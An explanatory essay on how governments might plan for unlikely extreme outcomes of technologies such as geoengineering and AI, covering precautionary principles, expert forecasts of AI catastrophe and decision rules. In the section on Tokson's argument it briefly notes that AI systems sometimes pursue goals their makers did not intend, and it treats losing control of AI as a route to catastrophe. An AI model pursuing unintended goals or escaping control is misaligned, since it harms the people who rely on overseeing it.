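# How to plan policy for unlikely but extreme technological outcomes

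## The planning problem: two unlikely extremes and an ordinary middle

Governments often have to set policy for a technology before anyone knows what it will do. Most inventions turn out to have ordinary effects, such as making some work cheaper, causing some accidents, and raising familiar legislative questions about safety standards and liability. But a few, including nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, deliberate interventions in the climate and artificial intelligence (AI), have led well-informed people to worry about an irreversible disaster, and several of these might also do immense good. An *extreme outcome*, or tail, is a result that most people think is unlikely and that would be far better or far worse than the likely ones.

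Planning is difficult because these futures call for different laws. Rules suited to a catastrophe would needlessly burden an ordinary product and might also block the great benefit, while rules suited to an ordinary product would leave a country exposed if the catastrophe happened. Because the extremes are unlikely, a government that ignores them will usually look right afterwards, even if it chose badly.

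The problem is acute in AI policy, where the essay *How I Approach AI Policy* calls it a "policy planning problem". Some people expect that AI systems will soon be able to do all human cognitive work without supervision. Others think such systems are impossible, or don't take the idea seriously, but still expect very good language models (the systems that produce text in today's chatbots). Both groups are optimistic about the technology but disagree about what it will become, and a legislature has to write one set of laws for both.

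### Baum's great downside dilemma

Seth Baum (2014) describes the hardest version of this problem in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*. Civilization must decide whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked out, but could end civilization if it did not. Baum compares this to a game of Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people with a decent life would refuse to play, but someone broke and ill, with few years left, might accept because the money could pay for a cure. The decision therefore depends on what life is like for those who decline, as well as on the odds and the prize.

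Baum's oldest example is the Trinity test of 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Some of the physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance exceptionally small, yet in their 1946 report on the question they still called further work "highly desirable". The fact that the atmosphere did not ignite proves little about whether the test was a sound decision, since a test with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would also probably have ended safely. People are reassured today because better physics explains why such explosions cannot ignite the atmosphere.

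Whether to use stratospheric geoengineering, which means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight, is still undecided. The particles fall out within about five or ten years, so they have to be replaced continually. If a war or a pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would quickly rise again, harming people already struggling with that disaster. Baum cites an estimate that nuclear war has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening in any year, and infers that it becomes virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in 500 years is more than 99%. At 0.1%, it is about 39%, and near-certainty takes thousands of years. Either rate is a serious concern for a programme that may have to run for centuries. But not using geoengineering also carries an extreme risk, because unchecked warming could make parts of the world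 too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors.

Baum's other current case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across a wide range of domains. Suppose that launching an AGI carried a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that the population doubles while people live as well as before. The expected population would be the same with or without the launch, since a 50% chance of double and a 50% chance of zero average out to the current population. Baum leaves open whether humanity would therefore be indifferent, and whether a 51% chance of the good outcome would be enough to go ahead. Baum also asks how the risk of extinction from other causes should affect the decision. If that risk were 60% without AGI, launching an AGI with a 50% risk would be safer, at least on survival alone.

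Baum's dilemma has two possible outcomes, success and catastrophe. Most real planning must also consider the ordinary outcomes between them, and these change the choice. A country that refuses a technology probably gives up modest but useful benefits, and only possibly immense ones. If it accepts the technology, it will probably see years of ordinary results, which may be weak evidence about either extreme. Ambitious technologies are also not necessarily very dangerous. Baum lists fusion power, space colonization and sustainable design as technologies with large possible benefits and no significant risk of ending civilization.

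### Unknown odds and harm that cannot be undone

In everyday speech, "risk" covers any kind of danger. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three cases. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have only vague probabilities or none. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

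*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which no one can give defensible probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, uses the term more broadly to include cases where experts or stakeholders cannot agree on how a system works or how to value the results. Car accidents are a matter of risk rather than deep uncertainty, because insurers have long records of them. The radio message that astronomers at Arecibo sent in 1974 towards stars 25,000 light years away is a case of deep uncertainty. Baum uses it as another example of the dilemma, since nobody knows whether anyone will receive it or how they would respond. There is no record of earlier contacts, and any reply is about 50,000 years off. Many technologies fall between these two cases. People have some sense of which outcomes are more likely, but not enough to defend specific probabilities.

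As Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Even an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. In practice, irreversibility is a matter of degree and depends on how much it would cost to restore the earlier state, which can be anything from cheap to impossible.

Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of irreversibility. The first comes from economics and concerns *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Sunstein retells a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. If the authorities preserve it this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't undo clear-cutting. If they are unsure of the costs and benefits,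 and expect to learn more, they should be willing to pay something to keep the forest standing for now. The second meaning comes from ethics. A lost species is unique, and people who mourn it do not think any amount of money would replace it. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses.

Restricting a technology can also do irreversible harm. Sunstein stresses that there may be irreversible losses on every side of a decision. Money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered, and a country that gives up coal may rely more on nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own. Delaying a medicine is also irreversible for the patients who die waiting. Irreversibility therefore cannot decide a case by itself, and policymakers still have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses.

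### The precautionary and proactionary principles

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one argument for delay, but a government may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense.

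According to a Cato Institute article, the strong version apparently first won international recognition in 1982, when the United Nations World Charter for Nature suggested that activities should not go ahead while their possible harms are poorly understood. A much-cited later statement came from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should carry the burden of proof. The Cato Institute article observes that the strong version is not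 limited to serious or irreversible damage. Unlike Principle 15, the Wingspread statement also does not limit precautions to cost-effective ones.

Shifting the burden of proof usually means that a proponent must show safety up to some threshold before going ahead, where previously an opponent had to show harm up to some threshold before a ban. Critics often take it to mean that an inventor must prove a product harmless beyond all doubt, which nobody could do, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misconception. The rule's effect depends almost entirely on where the regulator sets the threshold, and the Wingspread participants did not set one.

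After a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, the philosopher Max More wrote the *proactionary principle* as a reply. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. More argues that decision-makers should consider the harms of a restriction, including lost opportunities, as fully as the direct effects of the technology. They should also judge natural and technological dangers by the same standard, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and arrange in advance to review their decisions.

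In one clause, More would consider restrictions only when a possible impact has both significant probability and significant severity. Taken literally, this rules out acting against an improbable catastrophe, however bad. But More also tells decision-makers to prefer the measures with the highest expected value and to prioritise irreversible effects over temporary ones, and either instruction could favour acting. The text does not resolve this conflict.

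The Wingspread participants and More both want an open process in which decision-makers listen to the people affected and examine every alternative, including doing nothing. More's quotation of the Wingspread statement stops just before that part. They mainly disagree about who has to produce evidence and what happens until someone can. Under deep uncertainty that may take decades, so the default may in effect be the policy. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) therefore treats the initial legal default as the crucial issue, while allowing that many hybrids lie between the two principles.

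### Caution, moderation and permissiveness

Caution means withholding permission, or imposing strict limits, until there is good evidence that a technology is safe enough. Its defenders point to cases like asbestos, where officials waited for proof of a link to lung disease and got it too late to prevent severe damage. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. Defenders can therefore argue that the people who stand to gain will lobby before many of those who stand to lose know they are at risk. Putting the burden of proof on a firm also gives it a reason to look for problems, which it might prefer not to do if its product were legal until someone proved harm. Finally, caution is meant to prevent mistakes that would destroy a society, because it could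 not learn from those as it can from most others.

Moderation means matching the strength of a measure to the strength of the evidence and the size of the threat. The philosopher David Resnik calls for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) gives another reason for proportion, which is that regulation, like technology, brings both opportunities and risks and can create one danger while reducing another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) takes a similar view of AI, accepting restrictions for safety but arguing that they should be tailored to specific, measurable risks, partly because broader interventions could leave advanced AI in the hands of a few. Moderates can tighten or loosen policy as evidence comes in, rather than relying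 entirely on one forecast.

Permissiveness means letting people build and use a technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear, through liability, compensation and repair. More argues that consistent precaution in the past would have deprived the world of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. Because richer countries are healthier, a restriction that slows growth can also shorten lives without anyone tracing a death to it. People learn about a technology largely by using it, which a ban prevents. If the good extreme is possible, blocking it could be the largest irreversible loss.

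Each of these positions is weakest at the extremes. Liability is useless against a harm that leaves nobody to sue. Considering only measurable risks may leave out the catastrophe people fear most, because no one has yet learned to measure it. Requiring evidence of safety can block a technology permanently if the only way to get the evidence is to use it. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observe in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people demand before acting is also likely to depend on their interests. A company that profits from drilling can act first and fix problems later, while neighbours who drink the water would rather wait.

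### Four things that "starting to legislate" can mean

People who disagree about when to start legislating are often talking about different acts. A legislature may start *deliberating* by holding hearings, commissioning studies and asking what it would do if an extreme outcome seemed to be approaching. It may start *building the state's knowledge and staff* by paying for research, collecting data and hiring people who understand the technology. It may *enact a law*. It may also *make restrictions bind*, so that something people could lawfully do becomes illegal from a set date.

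Some of these acts are much more burdensome than others. Deliberation takes legislators' time, and expertise takes public money. An enacted law takes political effort, and companies begin to plan around it. But most of the losses More complains of, such as the abandoned product or the experiment nobody ran, come from binding restrictions or the expectation of them. In the 1990s the US Congress had NASA track large asteroids that might hit the Earth, a case the World Economic Forum (2018) recalls in an article on AGI. The programme built knowledge about an unlikely danger without restricting anyone.

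The four do not always come in order. The US National Environmental Policy Act is a binding law that mainly requires deliberation. Federal agencies must discuss the irreversible commitments a project would involve, and courts have insisted that they do so before making those commitments. The Rio Declaration has separate principles for scientific capacity, public participation, legislation and impact assessment, but does not put them in order. A legislature can also pass a law years before it binds anyone, by setting either a later date for it to take effect or a *trigger*, an observable event or threshold, fixed in advance, that brings a rule into force.

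Once the acts are separate, a person can consistently want some of them early and others late. Baum, for example, holds that research and assessment should begin at once for both geoengineering and AGI, but that the decision to launch can wait. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also makes an argument that bears mainly on the early work. It says that waiting for experts to agree is not viable, because they may go on disagreeing until events settle the question, and that many preparations will not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. This is a strong reason to hold hearings and hire staff now, but a much weaker reason to restrict anything now. Someone with More's view of innovation could accept the whole argument, and might even have a special interest in starting early, since a legislature that first takes up a subject in the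 middle of an emergency is unlikely to write a narrow law.

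## Estimating how likely the extreme outcomes are

A legislature needs some idea of how unlikely an outcome is before it can decide how much effort to devote to it. There are no records of an event that has never happened, so officials have to ask people for their judgment, and the answers depend a good deal on how officials ask.

### Turning a worry into a question

Nobody can check the forecast that "AI could be a disaster" until someone defines "disaster" and sets a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI catastrophe as AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. The institute asked for the probability of this happening by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

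Small details in how a question defines an event can decide whether something counts as that event. In the same survey, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

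The next step is to break the outcome into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened. For an AI catastrophe, a forecaster might estimate how likely people are to build a sufficiently powerful system, how likely they would then be to lose control of it, and how likely that loss of control would be to kill a tenth of humanity. People who disagree about the overall probability can then find out which event they disagree about. But a chain describes only one route to the outcome, so a forecaster who leaves out the other routes will underestimate the overall probability.

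It also helps to ask several kinds of people. Specialists know the technology, but many chose their field because they already thought it would change the world. Good general forecasters know less about it but have more practice at weighing evidence.

Finally, the answers should be reported with their spread, because a single median hides both individual experts' uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked people for a low, a middle and a high forecast of the same quantity. The median expert's middle forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The median low forecast was 9%, meaning a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least that high. Across all such questions, about half of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between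 experts.

### How a chain of uncertain steps behaves

Suppose that a catastrophe requires four steps, and an analyst thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The average for each step is 30%, so the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81%, even though no single step is far-fetched.

The average conceals a wide range. Each step can take either of two values, so there are 16 equally likely combinations:

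| Steps whose true probability is 50% | Combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.05% |
| Two | 6 | 0.25% |
| Three | 4 | 1.25% |
| Four | 1 | 6.25% |

The median is 0.25%, less than a third of the mean. The worst combination contributes almost half of the mean, although the analyst gives it only a one-in-16 chance of being true.

The true risk is roughly as likely to be above the median of 0.25% as below it. But an analyst calculating *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, needs the mean, because their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is the average of the risk across all the cases that might be true.

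The choice of average can change the headline estimate a great deal. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates ran a calculation of this kind for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and gave a best estimate of about 1.6%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.7%. Bates warned that "means are misleading" here and stressed that the risk was more likely than not to be under 3%. The geometric mean of the odds gives very low estimates so much influence that a single estimate of zero would make the whole figure zero. It is a reasonable description of a typical case, but a calculation of expected losses needs the ordinary mean.

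The four-step example also assumes that the analyst's errors on different steps are independent. If an analyst who is too optimistic about one step is too optimistic about all of them, only the top and bottom rows of the table are possible, and the mean rises to 3.1%. The median is then no help, because half the probability is at 0.01% and half at 6.25%.

### What a large expert panel expected in 2026

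The most systematic current forecasts about AI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues described a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The survey also includes about 60 *superforecasters* and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by scoring in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

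Wave 9 of the survey, in May and June 2026, dealt with risks. Wave 10 followed in June and July and dealt with benefits, which the institute reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Both waves included forecasts under fixed scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

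| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 | – | 5% |

The forecast risk of catastrophe is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. These forecasts are conditional, so an overall estimate would also require the probability of each scenario. If the median forecasts are right and moderate progress carries a risk somewhere between the other two, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly between 2% and 10%.

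The panel considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Most expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A government that prepared only for extreme outcomes would therefore overlook the harm that forecasters think most probable, though some preparations might help with both.

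Most of the benefits in the table are experts' middle estimates for rapid progress, not their extreme ones. For growth, the institute also asked about the upper end, and the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at the recent 2%. Yet in most scenarios, forecasters expected average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Some doubted that people would share the wealth widely, and others feared a loss of purpose.

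The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports Wave 8 of the survey, from April and May 2026, in which panelists estimated how large AI's effect would be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which is reserved for changes like the rise of humans. Experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their expected level slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06.

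The scale measures the size of an effect, whether good or bad. Its results still matter for planning because the panel gave a probability of more than one third to changes at least as large as the arrival of farming, even though it considered the catastrophe unlikely. 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

### How much the forecasters know

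The main test of such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, then discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade each other.

The two groups ended far apart on AI. The median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe (with the same threshold of 10% of humanity) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For 2030, the figures were 0.35% and 0.01%. The institute offered participants money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds, according to its announcement of the results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, also reports that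 four months of discussion moved neither group much.

The gap may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People with high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so a general outlook on danger seems to affect all their answers. Shared error of this kind raised the mean in the four-step example.

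A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups changed their estimates little after working through the arguments together, although their views were closer on the next thousand years. Part of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon things might go wrong.

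By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reported that both groups had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups had overestimated climate technology. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were more than 30 times too high.

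LEAP's forecasts of AI's abilities may also be too low. In Wave 8, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May 2026, METR, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, had already measured one of Anthropic's models at 3.1 hours.

The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so officials cannot settle the long-term question by believing the most accurate forecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and as individuals they did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat that rule. An official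 with a pooled forecast of AI's near-term abilities should therefore also extend the current trend, although this is not possible for extinction because there is no trend to extend.

Most answers about existential risk will come too late to reward anyone for accurate forecasts, so researchers have looked for other incentives. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, discuss scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. In the tournament, those who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have understood the arguments better, or only known what most people thought.

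### When the wording changes the number

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to one in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

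Those answers differ by a factor of more than half a million. People who have never thought about a risk evidently pick a number that looks small on whatever scale they are given, and 2% looks small on a percentage scale. Superforecasters and specialists are probably less influenced by the scale, since they work with probabilities or already have a view, but the institute did not run the comparison on them. Until someone does, officials should discount public surveys of extinction risk almost entirely and treat expert surveys with some suspicion.

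Professionals can also get the wording wrong. In the first version of the LEAP report, Murphy and colleagues said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal pointed out that they had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Suppose an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, that 90% of the panel will recognise it if it happens, and that 20% will wrongly report it if it doesn't. That expert should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

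At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The team corrected the report but defended the question, arguing that researchers can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "really" was rapid. The team also said that the report's main findings did not depend on the question. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, and suggested asking people for their own beliefs as well as their predictions about the panel.

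The catastrophe forecasts of Wave 9 do not rely on this question. But an official would need the probability of rapid progress to combine the slow and rapid columns into one number, so the flaw matters more than its single line in a long report suggests. The critic who first noticed it also objected that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. None of the scenarios covers slower progress than that.

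### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. They reason that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, so a forecaster whose estimate is used to support the limit must be able to explain how they arrived at it.

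Forecasters could estimate the risk of extinction from AI in three ways. They could reason from past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. They could reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI. Otherwise, forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 75th-percentile estimate of extinction risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Among superforecasters alone, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

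Track records can't settle whose estimates of very unlikely events to believe, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and on those events the better one gains only about 0.01 of a point on average under the standard logarithmic score. The overall advantage is therefore about one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast. Because the effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to reveal who is better. Under another common measure, the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

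This is a strong argument against trusting someone's 1% estimate just because they are good at predicting elections. It shows that exaggeration would go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that forecasters exaggerate. To argue that they do, Narayanan and Kapoor point to selection (people who fear AI are more likely to study it) and to scoring rules that penalize a forecaster severely for calling something impossible if it then happens. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A reader who prefers the precautionary default, and would put the burden on developers, has no reason to ignore that possibility.

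Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have long acted on risks they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and genetic modification. Tokson also argues that history offers some guidance, because the steps that could lead to extinction by AI have precedents, even if the outcome itself may be new. AI systems already surpass people in some narrow fields, they sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others extinct. Forecasters can use such cases to estimate the probability of each step, then multiply the probabilities.

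The probabilities of the separate steps can be multiplied to estimate the risk, but the result is subject to the uncertainty in every step, and the precedents do not reduce that uncertainty much. Invasive species have wiped out island birds, but people may disagree about whether that is a close parallel to AI or no parallel at all. Tokson also relies on a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more, while the median AI expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction at 3%. The first part of Tokson's reply is more convincing, because a government can decide that a risk justifies some spending without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

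Other defenders of forecasting say that even rough numbers are useful. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. If one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, each can say in advance how much a large AI-assisted attack on a power grid would change their mind, which tells an official what to watch for. Revised forecasts can also reveal a growing danger. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. But that question was answered within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of that kind. Narayanan co-wrote the LEAP report, in which most of the questions concern measurable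 milestones.

A low estimate can also mislead officials because it may already assume protective action. One reader of the essay compared AI with an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects a mission to deflect it, forecasters may put the chance of an impact near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that estimate. Some participants in Wave 9 gave low probabilities of catastrophe partly because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Officials deciding whether to adopt a measure need two estimates, one with the measure and one without it.

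The dispute matters less for practical decisions than it seems. Some theorists doubt that anyone can avoid having probabilities altogether, but nobody in this argument can show that 0.38% is closer to the truth than 3%. If a measure is worth adopting at either figure, policymakers don't need to know which is closer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. But a burdensome restriction that makes sense only at 3% needs stronger evidence than a survey can provide.

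### Writing scenarios and pricing them

All of these methods start with an outcome that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more worried about outcomes that nobody has imagined. They divide possible catastrophes into the observed, the imagined but not yet seen, and the unknown. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event in memory is the worst that can happen.

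Their model is a US government exercise for insurers that sell terrorism cover. It describes a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and it gives the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

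Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe and pass it to a separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost, taking into account anything that had really happened in the meantime. The agency would combine their figures into an updated estimate of that kind of risk, publish it with the story, and then begin another.

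The simplest version uses standard insurance arithmetic. Total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event, Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where the number of events N is random. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often events occur, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of events a year multiplied by the average loss. An event that happens once in a thousand years and costs $200 billion has an expected cost of $200 million a year, although in nearly every year it costs nothing.

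Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to stop a story's vividness from inflating its estimated probability. Carpenter and colleagues also think the process could reduce exaggerated fears, since a disaster that sounds plausible in outline may seem much less so once someone has to explain each stage. They show mathematically that, under certain assumptions about costs, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. One of those assumptions is that nobody forgets or loses a scenario once it is written down.

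The Atlanta exercise is a limited precedent for AI. Insurers mainly estimate how much a bomb would cost, which they can work out from maps and policies. They are not asked how likely the bomb is, and for AI the likelihood is the hard part. Each detail that makes a story easier to price also makes it less probable, so the agency would need to add up many stories to estimate a category of risk, and could never be sure how much it had missed. The method is more promising for finding out what might go wrong, and where someone could intervene, than for producing reliable probabilities. It also covers only harms, so a government that wants to plan for both extremes would have to commission stories of great success too, and estimate what it would lose by preventing those successes.

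## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are small or unknown

Even an official who fully trusts a forecast needs a rule for deciding how to act on it. Two people can agree that a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but disagree about banning it, because they use different rules for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes.

### Four rules and one invented technology

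In cost-benefit analysis, officials usually choose the policy with the highest *expected value*. Under *maximin*, which requires no probabilities, they choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

*Minimax regret* also works without probabilities. For each possible future, officials work out how much worse each policy would do than the best policy for that future. This shortfall is the policy's regret. They then choose the policy whose largest regret across all futures is smallest.

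Officials may also *ignore risks below a threshold* of probability. According to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

Suppose a new technology has a 97% chance of being ordinary, a 2% chance of being utopian and a 1% chance of being catastrophic. A government can allow free development, require safeguards at each stage, or ban the technology. The payoffs below are invented. They are in units of value, not money, and compare each result with life without the technology.

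| Policy | Ordinary (97%) | Utopian (2%) | Catastrophic (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free development | 10 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| Staged safeguards | 9 | 900 | −800 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards reduce the benefit by a tenth in either good future and prevent 60% of the harm in the bad one. Their expected value is 0.97 × 9 + 0.02 × 900 − 0.01 × 800, or 18.73, compared with 9.7 for free development.

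Minimax regret favors the safeguards, which never fall more than 800 short of the best policy. If the future is catastrophic, the ban is best and free development falls 2,000 short. If the future is utopian, free development is best and the ban falls 1,000 short. If officials instead ignore outcomes with a probability below 5%, both extremes drop out and they compare only the ordinary payoffs.

| Rule | Free development | Staged safeguards | Ban | Choice |
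|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9.7 | 18.73 | 0 | Safeguards |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −2,000 | −800 | 0 | Ban |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 2,000 | 800 | 1,000 | Safeguards |
| 5% threshold (ordinary payoff) | 10 | 9 | 0 | Free development |

Each of the three policies is best under at least one rule, although everyone here accepts the same forecast.

The option with the highest expected value can stay the same across a range of forecasts. If the chance of utopia stays at 2% and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the chance of an ordinary future is 0.98 − *p*. Free development is then worth 29.8 − 2,010*p*, and the safeguards are worth 26.82 − 809*p*. The safeguards have the highest expected value when *p* is between about 0.25%, below which free development is better, and about 3.3%, above which a ban is better. An official who can't tell whether the risk is 0.5% or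 3% therefore doesn't need a better forecast to choose the safeguards.

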